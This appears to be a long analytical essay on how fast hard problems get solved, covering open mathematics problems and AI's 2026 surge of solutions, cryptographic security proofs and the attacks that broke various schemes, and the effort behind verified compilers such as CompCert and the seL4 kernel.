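Some of these biases disappear if the forecaster uses a list published before its problems were solved, because unsolved problems stay on the list even if people lose interest in them. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gathered several such lists for *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). We can use its counts to calculate a rate for each list by dividing the logarithm of (problems at the start / problems still open) by the number of years.

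| List | Problems at the start | Solved | Years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Hilbert's problems, 1900 | 19, leaving out 9 with a vague or disputed status | 12 | 126 | 0.8% |
| Stephen Smale's problems, 1998 | 18 | 5 | 28 | 1.2% |
| Millennium Prize Problems, 2000 | 7 | 1 | 26 | 0.6% |
| Ben Green's open problems, 2018 | 101 | 13 by the end of 2025 | 7 | 2.0% |

The lists are short, and one more solution would have doubled the figure for the Millennium problems. Green has also revised his list, so it is not quite a fixed set. Even so, the results are close to the 0.6% and 1% from Wikipedia, which suggests that faulty memory did not distort those estimates much, at least for problems of similar fame. The higher rate for Green's list makes sense because it is a working list in a few areas of mathematics, not a selection of the greatest open questions.

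The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, has no reliable entry dates, so we cannot calculate a solution rate. Researchers had solved 13 of the problems by 2010 and 17 by August 2026. We would expect this slowdown if they solved the easier problems first.

METR compiled these lists to test whether AI had sped up discovery, and at the time they gave only weak evidence that it had. In 2026, AI helped solve the Jacobian conjecture on Smale's list, as well as one problem and half of another on Green's list. The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026). AI produced none of the solutions on the Hilbert, Millennium Prize or Open Problems Project lists.

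The much longer Erdős list showed a clearer rise. METR warned that the list's solution dates were unreliable, but AI produced many solutions in 2026. By August the site had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. In May a second DeepMind team reported that its AI agent solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. That is 2.5% in a single pass, slightly more than the share of Green's list that mathematicians solved in an average year.

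### The wave of 2026

The August counts were soon out of date. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI had already published on 1 August, solved problems whose main result had not been improved for at least a decade. In September OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to find a singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, as Kakaes reported in *Quanta Magazine*. This settled one of the six Millennium problems still open in METR's count. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. These two solutions came within about three months, after 26 years in which mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem.

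Famous successes don't show how often AI succeeds, because nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts failed. After the August release, an OpenAI researcher said that the company had tried other major problems without success, but gave no number. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a curated set of open problems for testing AI, says that AI results are impressive, but that without a "denominator" it is difficult to tell how common such successes are among the problems that matter.

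The release that OpenAI announced on 6 October in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* did come with a denominator. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give a breakdown:

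- 63% of the 372 are full solutions, which makes about 234, or 6% of the problems posed.
- Another 27% settle special cases.
- 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.
- 21% are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs.

Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

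The work was also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the model needed about 12,000 hours for all 4,000 problems, equal to six years for a person working 2,000 hours a year.

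The 372 include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by language models in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). At the old rate of 1% a year, about five of the 500 would be resolved in the first year. The October release resolved 18% of them at once. Later editions of the list will not show this, because ProofAtlas replaces resolved problems with others, so measuring a rate requires following a single edition.

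### The new rate

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, made the most useful count so far. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months before December 2026. That was more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

If all 100 problems were open at the start, 68% were still open after six months. The hazard rate is then −ln(0.68)/0.5, or about 0.77 a year, and the half-life is 0.693/0.77 = 0.90 years, just under 11 months. A hazard rate this high is well above the chance of a solution within a year, which is 1 − 0.68², or 54%, because fewer problems are open at the start of the second six months.

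The starting number could be lower than 100, because the 100 may include problems that mathematicians solved between 1992 and 2025. There were at most 31 of those, so as few as 69 problems may have been open when the six months began. With 69, the rate would be about 1.25 a year and the half-life less than seven months. With either starting number, the rate is far higher than any in the earlier record.

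The AI Impacts rate of 0.006 and djbinder's 0.77 measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that mathematics has become 130 times faster. The Kaplan-Meier curve lines problems up by age and so mixes solutions from several centuries, while djbinder's count covers a single half-year. The events of 2026 would hardly change the curve, because the conjectures were settled at ordinary ages for famous conjectures. The Jacobian conjecture was 87 years old, the unit distance conjecture (an Erdős problem that AI settled in May) was 80, and the Riemann hypothesis was 167. It was unusual for so many to be settled in the same few months, and only a count of solutions per calendar year shows this.

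djbinder's own history offers a fairer comparison. At most 31 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, and 32 in six months is a pace of 64 a year, so the increase is about seventyfold. Even this is probably too high as a description of a typical recent year, since the six months were chosen with the wave already under way. If the same 32 solutions were the only ones in the whole of 2026, the rate for the year would be 0.39.

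There is also little reason to expect the rate to stay the same. The first problems solved are presumably the ones that suit current models best, and about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model tried led to no published result. Running it for another three hours on each of those would probably solve far fewer than 9% of them. Better models or longer runs could raise the rate. Progress seems unlikely to stop just because the false conjectures run out, since most of AI's results are not counterexamples. djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

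### What a base rate is worth when the labour changes

A forecaster who applied the old rate to djbinder's 100 problems would have expected half a solution in those six months. There were 32, too many to explain by luck. The forecaster would have been wrong to assume that the people and tools working on the problems would stay much the same, an assumption the letter to *New Scientist* had criticised in 2011.

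A longer list of conjectures with perfect dates would only have given a more precise estimate of the same 1%. The useful evidence was about the new kind of labour, and it appeared first on minor problems. On 4 January 2026, two amateurs in their early twenties used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve an obscure Erdős problem about divisibility. The unit distance conjecture followed in May, and the Riemann hypothesis less than eleven months after the Erdős problem. Lists of great problems were a poor source of early signs of the change, because almost nothing on them is solved until a method is already very strong.

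The old rate remains a reasonable estimate of what human mathematicians achieve without AI, but it may be impossible to measure again. Noga Alon of Princeton, who by his own estimate has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because there was no longer any point. The supply of problems is also changing. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in September that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". People can invent new questions without limit, but nobody would learn anything from most of them. Future lists may therefore contain harder or less interesting problems, which would not be comparable with the conjectures on Wikipedia.

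Person-years also stop working as a unit of effort, because there is no fixed rate for converting three hours of computing for one result, or 10,000 agents for another, into months of a mathematician's time. A forecaster could measure effort in money instead, but the price of the same work falls with each new model.

So far, only the wait for a solution in principle has become shorter. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, although he expected some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understood them. Understanding the proofs may take much longer than finding them did. Bloom described a growing number of 100- to 200-page papers in which AI had found, checked and written up the proof, and which no human had read or was going to read.

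The estimated chance that P versus NP will be solved within the next year is 1% at a rate of 1% a year and 54% at djbinder's rate. Giving the two rates even odds yields about 27%, nearly all of it from the higher rate, which is based on six months of data. There is also some evidence specific to this problem. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP≠VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P≠NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. Aaronson raised his confidence in P≠NP by one percentage point, but declined to guess whether a proof would take a day or a year.

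## Cryptography: from a precise definition to protocols in use

The open question of P versus NP also limits what cryptographers can prove. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. If P equalled NP, there would be a fast way to break every such scheme, so nobody can prove one secure outright until someone settles the question. Cryptographers instead give conditional proofs, which show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem they believe to be hard, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. A security proof consists of a definition of "break" and an argument of this kind, called a reduction.

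A scheme can still fail after its security is proved, unlike a conjecture, which stays proved. The problem that the proof assumes is hard may turn out to be easy, or attackers may do something that the security definition left out.

### How a reduction works

Michael Rabin published an early and simple example in 1979. The public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message m, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by N. Suppose someone has a machine that undoes this by finding square roots. With N = 77, they can use it to find the factors of N:

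1. Pick a number, say 10, and square it. The remainder of 100 after division by 77 is 23.
2. Give 23 to the machine. Four numbers have squares that leave this remainder (10, 32, 45 and 67), and nothing in the input shows which one was picked.
3. If the answer is 32 or 45, subtract 10. The result shares a factor with 77: 32 − 10 = 22, which shares the factor 11.
4. If the answer is 10 or 67, start again with another number.

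Each attempt succeeds half the time, so the chance of failing twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Reading messages encrypted with Rabin's system is therefore at least as hard as factoring N.

The same four steps also work as an attack. An attacker who persuades the owner of the secret key to decrypt numbers of the attacker's choice can use those decryptions in place of the machine's output and learn the factors. Rabin's proof is correct, but it only covers attackers who cannot obtain such decryptions.

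### Why the definition was a main result

In the 1970s, people trusted a cryptographic scheme if others had tried and failed to break it. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a scheme based on the knapsack problem in 1978, and Adi Shamir broke its basic version in 1982.

That year Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali asked what it should mean for encryption to be secure. The obvious definition, that an eavesdropper cannot recover the message, is too weak. The plain form of RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. If a client only sends a broker "buy" or "sell", an eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the client's ciphertext.

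Goldwasser and Micali proposed a stronger requirement, semantic security, which says that anything an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about a message from its ciphertext could be worked out almost as well without it. In an equivalent test that is easier to use in proofs, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker is right noticeably more than half the time.

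A scheme that always produces the same ciphertext for a given message fails the test, so encryption has to involve randomness. This ruled out plain RSA. Goldwasser and Micali also gave a scheme that passed, assuming that certain squares modulo N are hard to tell from non-squares when N is hard to factor. It encrypts each bit separately as a number as long as N, so with an N of 1,024 bits, a message grows about a thousandfold.

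Hardly anyone used that scheme, but the definition lasted because it specified what later designers had to prove. Around 1990 cryptographers extended it to attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted, the kind of attack that breaks Rabin's scheme. Such attacks seemed an academic concern until 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt a recorded web session by sending the server about a million trial messages and observing its error messages. The extended definition had covered this kind of attack for several years, but the web was using a message format that nobody had proved secure.

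### Homomorphic encryption: a falling price

Gentry answered the 1978 question about encrypted data in 2009, 31 years later. In his type of scheme, every ciphertext contains some random noise, and each calculation adds more until decryption fails. Decryption removes the noise, but it normally requires the secret key. Gentry's main idea was to run the decryption procedure itself on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message with less noise. A scheme that can handle its own decryption plus one more step can therefore handle a calculation of any length. Cryptographers call this noise reduction bootstrapping, and it accounted for most of the computation.

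In 2011 Gentry and Shai Halevi reported that one bootstrapping took 30 minutes at their largest setting, with a public key of 2.3 gigabytes. Léo Ducas and Daniele Micciancio cut the time to less than a second in 2015, and Ilaria Chillotti and colleagues cut it to less than a tenth of a second in 2016. The time therefore fell by a factor of 18,000 in five years, halving about every four months. The comparison is rough because the schemes and their security levels differ, but computers sped up by far less than that, so most of the gain must have come from better mathematics.

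Even at a tenth of a second per step, a computer can do only ten such steps a second, while an ordinary processor does billions of simple operations on unencrypted data. Products have got round this partly by avoiding the slow step, bootstrapping. The library that Apple published for its lookups does without it, which works because a lookup is short enough to finish before the noise gets too large. So the homomorphic encryption that came into wide use in the 2020s is a limited form that didn't need all of Gentry's result. By 2026 businesses were also buying homomorphic encryption from companies such as Duality Technologies, which Goldwasser co-founded.

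### Program obfuscation: solved in principle only

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still does the same job but nobody can understand how. A company could then hand out software that contains a secret without revealing it. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues defined obfuscation precisely. The natural definition requires that people learn nothing from the code that they could not learn by running the program. The group's main result was that some programs cannot be obfuscated in this sense. Roughly, they constructed programs that reveal a secret when given a working copy of themselves as input. Anyone who holds the code can supply that input, however scrambled the code is, but someone who can only run the program remotely cannot.

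"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" (2001) suggested a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For years it was unclear whether this could be achieved or what it would be useful for. In 2013 Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate obfuscator, and Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed how to build many other cryptographic tools from such an obfuscator.

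The candidate depended on multilinear maps, a new kind of mathematical object whose security nobody had studied for long. By 2016 other researchers had broken several of these maps and some of the obfuscators built on them. In 2020, 19 years after the definition, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai gave a construction based on four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. Their construction was far too slow for any useful program, and no general-purpose obfuscator of this kind appears to be in practical use.

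### Key exchange on the web: wide use came first

A browser and a web server that have never met need to agree on a secret key while an attacker reads, and perhaps alters, everything they send. Netscape released a protocol for this, SSL, in 1995. Its successors are called TLS. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published a formal definition of secure key exchange in 1993, with proofs for parties who already share a secret. By 1998 there were proofs for strangers who use public keys. But the designers of the web's protocols did not start from this work, and they spent two decades repairing what they had released:

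- In 1998 Bleichenbacher published his attack on the message format.
- In 2009 researchers found that an attacker could insert text at the start of someone else's session.
- In 2014 the POODLE attack forced browsers back to the SSL version of 1996 and then decrypted parts of the traffic.
- In 2015 two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, made servers fall back on the weak keys that US export rules had required in the 1990s.
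- In 2017 Hanno Böck and colleagues found that variants of Bleichenbacher's attack still worked against some of the world's largest sites, 19 years after he had published it.

Proofs for TLS came late. Tibor Jager and colleagues published the first full proof for an unmodified version in 2012, and it covered only one of the protocol's many modes. TLS could not meet the usual definition because it encrypted part of the negotiation with the new key, which gave an attacker a way to recognise the key, so they had to invent a new definition.

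For TLS 1.3, the standards group reversed the order of release and analysis. It worked through 28 drafts between 2014 and 2018 while academic teams tried to prove each one secure or break it. The new version dropped the old message format and used separate keys for the negotiation, which made proofs easier. In 2016, Cas Cremers and colleagues found that an attacker could impersonate a user under a proposed addition to the tenth draft, and the designers fixed the problem before release. Some teams also wrote implementations that a computer could check against a specification.

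In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron still found a flaw that the proofs had not ruled out. When two machines share a key in advance and both can act as client or server, an attacker can trick one of them into connecting to itself. The proofs covered only machines with fixed roles. The attack affects few ordinary websites, and TLS 1.3 has a much better record than earlier versions, although it has been in use for less time.

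### When a solved problem reopens

After Bleichenbacher's attack, OAEP was the natural replacement for the old message format. Bellare and Rogaway had designed it in 1994 to mix a message with random bits before encrypting it with RSA or a similar function. Industry standards adopted it largely because it came with a proof of security against attackers who can obtain decryptions.

In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in OAEP's security proof, which only covered attackers who stop asking for decryptions before they see the ciphertext they want to read. He also showed that no proof of the usual type could close the gap for every function OAEP was meant to work with. Later that year Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues used a special property of RSA to prove that OAEP is secure with RSA itself. The error had gone unnoticed for seven years. The repair took months and required no changes to the software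 in use.

The two failures of 2022 were much harder to recover from. Both happened in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, to find public-key schemes that would resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and the elliptic-curve schemes that secure most web connections. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, had reached the final round when Ward Beullens broke its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, which grew out of a 2011 proposal, had advanced to a fourth round. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover a key for its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. In both cases a problem that the designers had believed to be hard turned out to be much easier, and SIKE could not be repaired.

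### A competition with a known denominator

NIST's list of entries, like Hilbert's and Smale's lists of problems, was complete before anyone knew how the entries would fare. The agency issued its call for submissions in December 2016, received 82 by the deadline a year later, and accepted 69 as complete. It chose four winners in July 2022 and published standards for three of them in August 2024, under eight years after the call.

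In 2023 Daniel Bernstein, who had co-designed several of the submissions, counted how many had been broken. He considered a submission broken if its smallest version turned out to be easier to break than AES-128, a widely used cipher whose strength NIST had set as the minimum.

| Group | Submissions | Known to be broken by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted entries | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Entries still unbroken at the end of the first round, January 2019 | 48 | 12 (25%) |
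| Entries that NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

Researchers broke 21 of the 69 designs in the first 13 months, a hazard rate for design failure of about 0.34 a year. Over the next four to five years they broke 12 of the remaining 48, including SIKE and Rainbow, a rate of about 0.06 a year. The risk fell by a factor of five or six once the weakest designs were gone.

The entries that NIST's experts picked held up no better than the rest, probably because cryptographers concentrated their attacks on the schemes still under consideration. If so, some of the other "unbroken" entries survived only because people stopped attacking them. The years a design has gone unbroken are therefore weak evidence of its security unless we also know how hard people tried to break it.

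### Weaknesses found with AI in 2026

In 2022 NIST asked for additional signature schemes, and one candidate, HAWK, went through two rounds of expert review in two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Earlier work had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack, but left open whether anyone could find one, and the model did. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this type of cryptography and mostly advised on organising the work.

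The attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack takes three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would have removed much of its appeal. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

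The same model made the best attack on a weakened form of AES 200 to 800 times faster. This form uses seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is still impractical, since it needs 2^105 chosen messages. The model's early runs ended with the conclusion that nothing easy was left to find, and the researcher had to prompt it several times to look for new ideas. It then found the attack in a week. Anthropic needed nearly a month of work by two researchers to become confident that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it produces the right key.

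AI has also changed what cryptographers can assume. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, holds that the time to solve a standard logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), an article for China Science Daily, reports that OpenAI published a refutation in October 2026, found by its AI and verified in Lean. Other researchers soon used the refutation to attack structured lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions on which NIST's main new standards are based. The gain is slight, and *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a new review group of cryptographers, calls these attacks "slightly subexponential".

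CIRG wrote its statement about a separate discovery, which Anthropic published on 30 November. It is a method for attacking some structured lattices with a quantum computer, and for large enough lattices it takes far fewer steps than anyone had thought possible. At the sizes in use, the method would take more than 2^1000 operations, vastly more than older attacks. CIRG expects the method to improve and cannot say whether improvements will ever threaten the standards. Other results in the same release strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure.

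A more serious announcement followed within days, on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed", but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods and have not named the affected schemes. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had been briefed on the findings. In a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), he advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves.

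If Prince is right, the weakness went unpublished for four decades or more in the most heavily studied public-key schemes in the world. It would also affect TLS 1.3, which normally relies on elliptic curves. The protocol's proofs would still be correct, but one of their assumptions would be false. Much of the web already has a second layer of protection. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, one of the standards from the competition, usually together with an older method. Traffic recorded before the switch to ML-KEM lacks this protection. The certificates that prove a website's identity also need replacing, and CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026) reports that Google plans to stop trusting one common elliptic-curve type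 in its Chrome browser.

Experts disagreed about how far this would go even before the December announcement. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, argued that all public-key encryption rests on shaky assumptions that AI might overturn. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more hopeful in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026), citing the wide safety margins that cryptographers build into their designs. In November, his *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) stressed the large gap between a publishable attack and one that can read real traffic. The AES and lattice results fit his view, since both leave the deployed systems far from being broken. HAWK's safety margin, however, was too narrow, and few people can yet judge the undisclosed findings.

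Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny. She has a commercial interest in the field, but the record of the competition supports her argument. For the same reason, CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. Those reports would supply the information that was missing for the competition entries nobody attacked.

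### Do proofs predict security in practice?

Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began a long dispute in 2004 with an essay that criticised the whole idea of "provable security". They thought the word "proof" gave users false confidence, and one of their main examples was OAEP, where experts had trusted a flawed argument for seven years. They also objected that definitions leave out things real attackers do, such as watching error messages or measuring how long a computer takes to respond.

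They also complain about the numbers in these proofs. A reduction may show that an attacker who breaks a scheme in time t can solve the hard problem in time t × 2^30. If the hard problem takes 2^80 steps, the proof guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least 2^50, which is within reach of a determined attacker. Designers often ignored such factors when they chose key sizes. The repaired proof for OAEP has a similar weakness and, read literally, guaranteed little for the keys then in use.

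Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied in 2006 that such faults are reasons for better definitions and more careful proofs. He and other critics argued that without a definition, nobody can say what a scheme is supposed to achieve. Shoup's discovery of the gap in OAEP also supports their view, because he found it by trying to follow the proof, and an informal argument would have given him much less to check.

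The histories give each side some support. The web's protocols failed repeatedly while they had no proofs, and the version that researchers analysed in advance has held up well. But its designers also removed many old features, which would have helped even without proofs. Nobody seems to have compared the failure rates of similar schemes with and without proofs, which would be a fairer test. In the cases here, attackers mostly exploited a false assumption or a gap in the definition, and seldom an error in the reduction. A proof therefore seems to be good evidence that a scheme is as strong as its assumptions, but the strength of those assumptions still has to be judged by how much effort people have put into breaking them.

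### The four dates and the effort

| Problem | Stated precisely | Solved in principle | Solved usably | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully homomorphic encryption | 1978 | 2009 | 2021, for a narrow task | By 2025, for narrow tasks |
| Program obfuscation | 2001 | 2020 (first candidate 2013) | Not yet | Not yet |
| Secure key exchange on the web | 1993 | 1998 | 2018 | About 2020 |
| Key exchange that resists quantum computers | 2016 | 2017 | 2024 | By 2026 |

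The 2018 date for the web is strict. TLS 1.2, from 2008, was reasonably safe for an expert who switched off the dangerous options, so a more lenient reader could shorten the wait from 25 years to 15. The last row looks fast because the count starts with NIST's call in 2016, but researchers had worked on suitable mathematics for decades before that. If any definition of the goal counts as a precise statement, the count should start much earlier.

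Nobody has published a count of the person-years behind any of these rows. In 2011 the US defence research agency DARPA announced a homomorphic encryption programme worth about $20 million. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, that pays for 80 person-years, all of them after Gentry had solved the problem in principle. If each of the competition's 69 teams had four people who spent six months on a design, they used 138 person-years before the reviewing began, but the team size and the six months are guesses. At $250,000 a year, the $100,000 that Anthropic spent on the HAWK attack would have paid one researcher for less than five months.

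## Verified compilers, operating systems and large proofs

A security proof covers a protocol on paper, but the program that implements it can still contain mistakes. In 2014 researchers found the Heartbleed bug, a missing length check in OpenSSL, a library many websites used for TLS. It let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory, although the protocol itself had no such flaw. Researchers use formal verification to try to rule out such mistakes by proving a theorem about the program.

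### What a proof about a program consists of

The theorem is that a program meets its specification on every possible input, not just the inputs tested. A specification is a precise statement of what counts as a correct result. For a sorting program, it might require that the output be in ascending order and contain exactly the same items as the input. But if the specification omits the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list will meet it, and the proof will still be valid.

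Such proofs are long and tedious, so instead of checking them by eye, people write them in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq (now called Rocq), and a small program checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it is then harmless for a language model to produce nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Users have to trust the checker and the specification, but not the person or model that wrote the proof.

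### The compiler problem in 1967

A compiler translates programmers' source code into machine instructions. It is correct if the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. An incorrect compiler can introduce a fault into a program whose source code has none.

McCarthy and Painter (1967), in *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions*, gave the first proof that a compiler was correct. Their source language had only constants, variables and addition. The target machine had one working register, the accumulator, and numbered storage registers. Their compiler handles a constant or a variable by loading it into the accumulator. For a sum, it compiles the first half, stores the result in the next free register, compiles the second half using only later registers, and adds the stored number. If x is 5 and y is 4, the compiled version of x + (y + 2) runs like this:

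1. Load x. The accumulator holds 5.
2. Store it in register 1.
3. Load y. The accumulator holds 4.
4. Store it in register 2.
5. Load 2.
6. Add register 2. The accumulator holds 6.
7. Add register 1. The accumulator holds 11.

The proof works by induction on the size of the expression, so it covers expressions of any length. Constants and variables obviously compile correctly. If both halves of a sum compile correctly, so does the sum, because the code for the second half never overwrites the register that holds the first result.

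McCarthy and Painter intended this as a prototype for usable compilers, and they ultimately wanted computers to check the proofs. A computer first checked a proof of this kind in 1972. Twenty years later, Flatau's *A Compiler for NQTHM* (1992) reported a machine-checked proof for a language close to McCarthy's pure Lisp, which was still far simpler than the languages of commercial software.

### CompCert

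A compiler for C is much harder to verify than one for sums. C programs can manipulate memory addresses directly, and the language standard leaves the result of some operations undefined. A useful C compiler also rearranges programs to make them faster, and each rearrangement could accidentally change what the program does.

Xavier Leroy's group in France published a verified back end for CompCert, a C compiler, in 2006. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) describes the larger system, which translates a large subset of C into code for PowerPC processors. Leroy split the job into many small translations through a series of intermediate languages and proved that each one preserves the program's behaviour, so the whole sequence does too. For some difficult steps, he verified a checker instead of the algorithm itself. For example, an unverified program assigns variables to registers,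 and a verified one checks the assignment.

CompCert's main theorem applies only if the compiler produces output and the source program has a defined meaning. CompCert can therefore refuse to compile a valid program without violating the theorem.

In *Verifying a compiler* (2011), Leroy put the work on his verified compiler at 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). By the time of a later talk, the compiler accepted almost all of C99, and Leroy called compiler proofs an old idea that "took a long time to scale".

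Four person-years is very little for a problem that had been open for about forty years, but the figure leaves out Coq, which other researchers had been developing since the 1980s, and decades of work on how to describe programming languages mathematically. A forecast based only on the final project would badly underestimate the effort, but adding everything the project relied on would include work that people did for other reasons.

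### Testing the verified compiler

CompCert's proof held up well in an experiment that wasn't designed with CompCert in mind. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake, so the researchers could find bugs without knowing the right answer in advance. The hard part was generating varied programs that avoided C's undefined operations, since compilers may legitimately disagree about those.

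In three years the team reported more than 325 new bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert and found six errors that produced wrong code, all in the part of the compiler that reads C source code. Leroy had not yet verified that part. Another fault came from CompCert's specification of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, the compiler sometimes produced invalid instructions, which the next program in the chain rejected.

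Leroy then extended the proof to more of the unverified part. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could no longer find wrong-code errors in the development version. The compiler had none of the optimisation mistakes that the team had found in all the others.

Ordinary compilers improved as well. In July 2019 John Regehr, who helped write Csmith, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight and found no faults. Developers had spent years fixing the bugs that Csmith can trigger, so this result doesn't show that LLVM had become as reliable as CompCert. A proof also rules out the errors that nobody has a way to trigger in testing, as long as the specification is right.

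CompCert's customers mainly use it for software in which a fault could kill people. The German company AbsInt has sold it since 2015, and the engine maker MTU used it for the controllers of emergency generators in nuclear power plants. CakeML, a verified compiler for the language ML first presented in 2014, has mostly academic users. Its proof extends to machine code, and its developers used it to compile itself. Most programmers still use GCC or LLVM because they support more languages and produce somewhat faster code, and because an ordinary program has far more errors of its own than the compiler adds.

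### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system has unrestricted control over the machine, so a single mistake in it can defeat every other protection. Research groups in the United States tried to verify kernels in the 1970s but completed only part of the proofs. At the time, verifying a whole program of useful size looked about thirty years away, and it did take about that long.

*seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2009) presented the first complete proof that a general-purpose operating-system kernel meets its specification. The kernel contains 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The team wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, then a more detailed design, then the C code. They proved that the design does only what the specification allows and that the code does only what the design allows, which implies that the kernel never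 crashes.

Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4, gives the length of the proof as 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 7,500 verified lines of C. That is 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Heiser (2009), another member of the team, broke down the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, as a working prototype | 2 |
| Writing, testing and debugging the C code | about 0.2 |
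| Proof tools and libraries | 10 |
| Proof of the kernel | 12 |
| Total, as Heiser rounded it | 25 |

Each person-year spent on the proof itself verified about 625 lines of C and produced 16,700 lines of proof, not far from CompCert's 12,500 lines of proof per person-year. At 625 lines of C per person-year, verifying the roughly 40 million lines of Linux would take 64,000 person-years.

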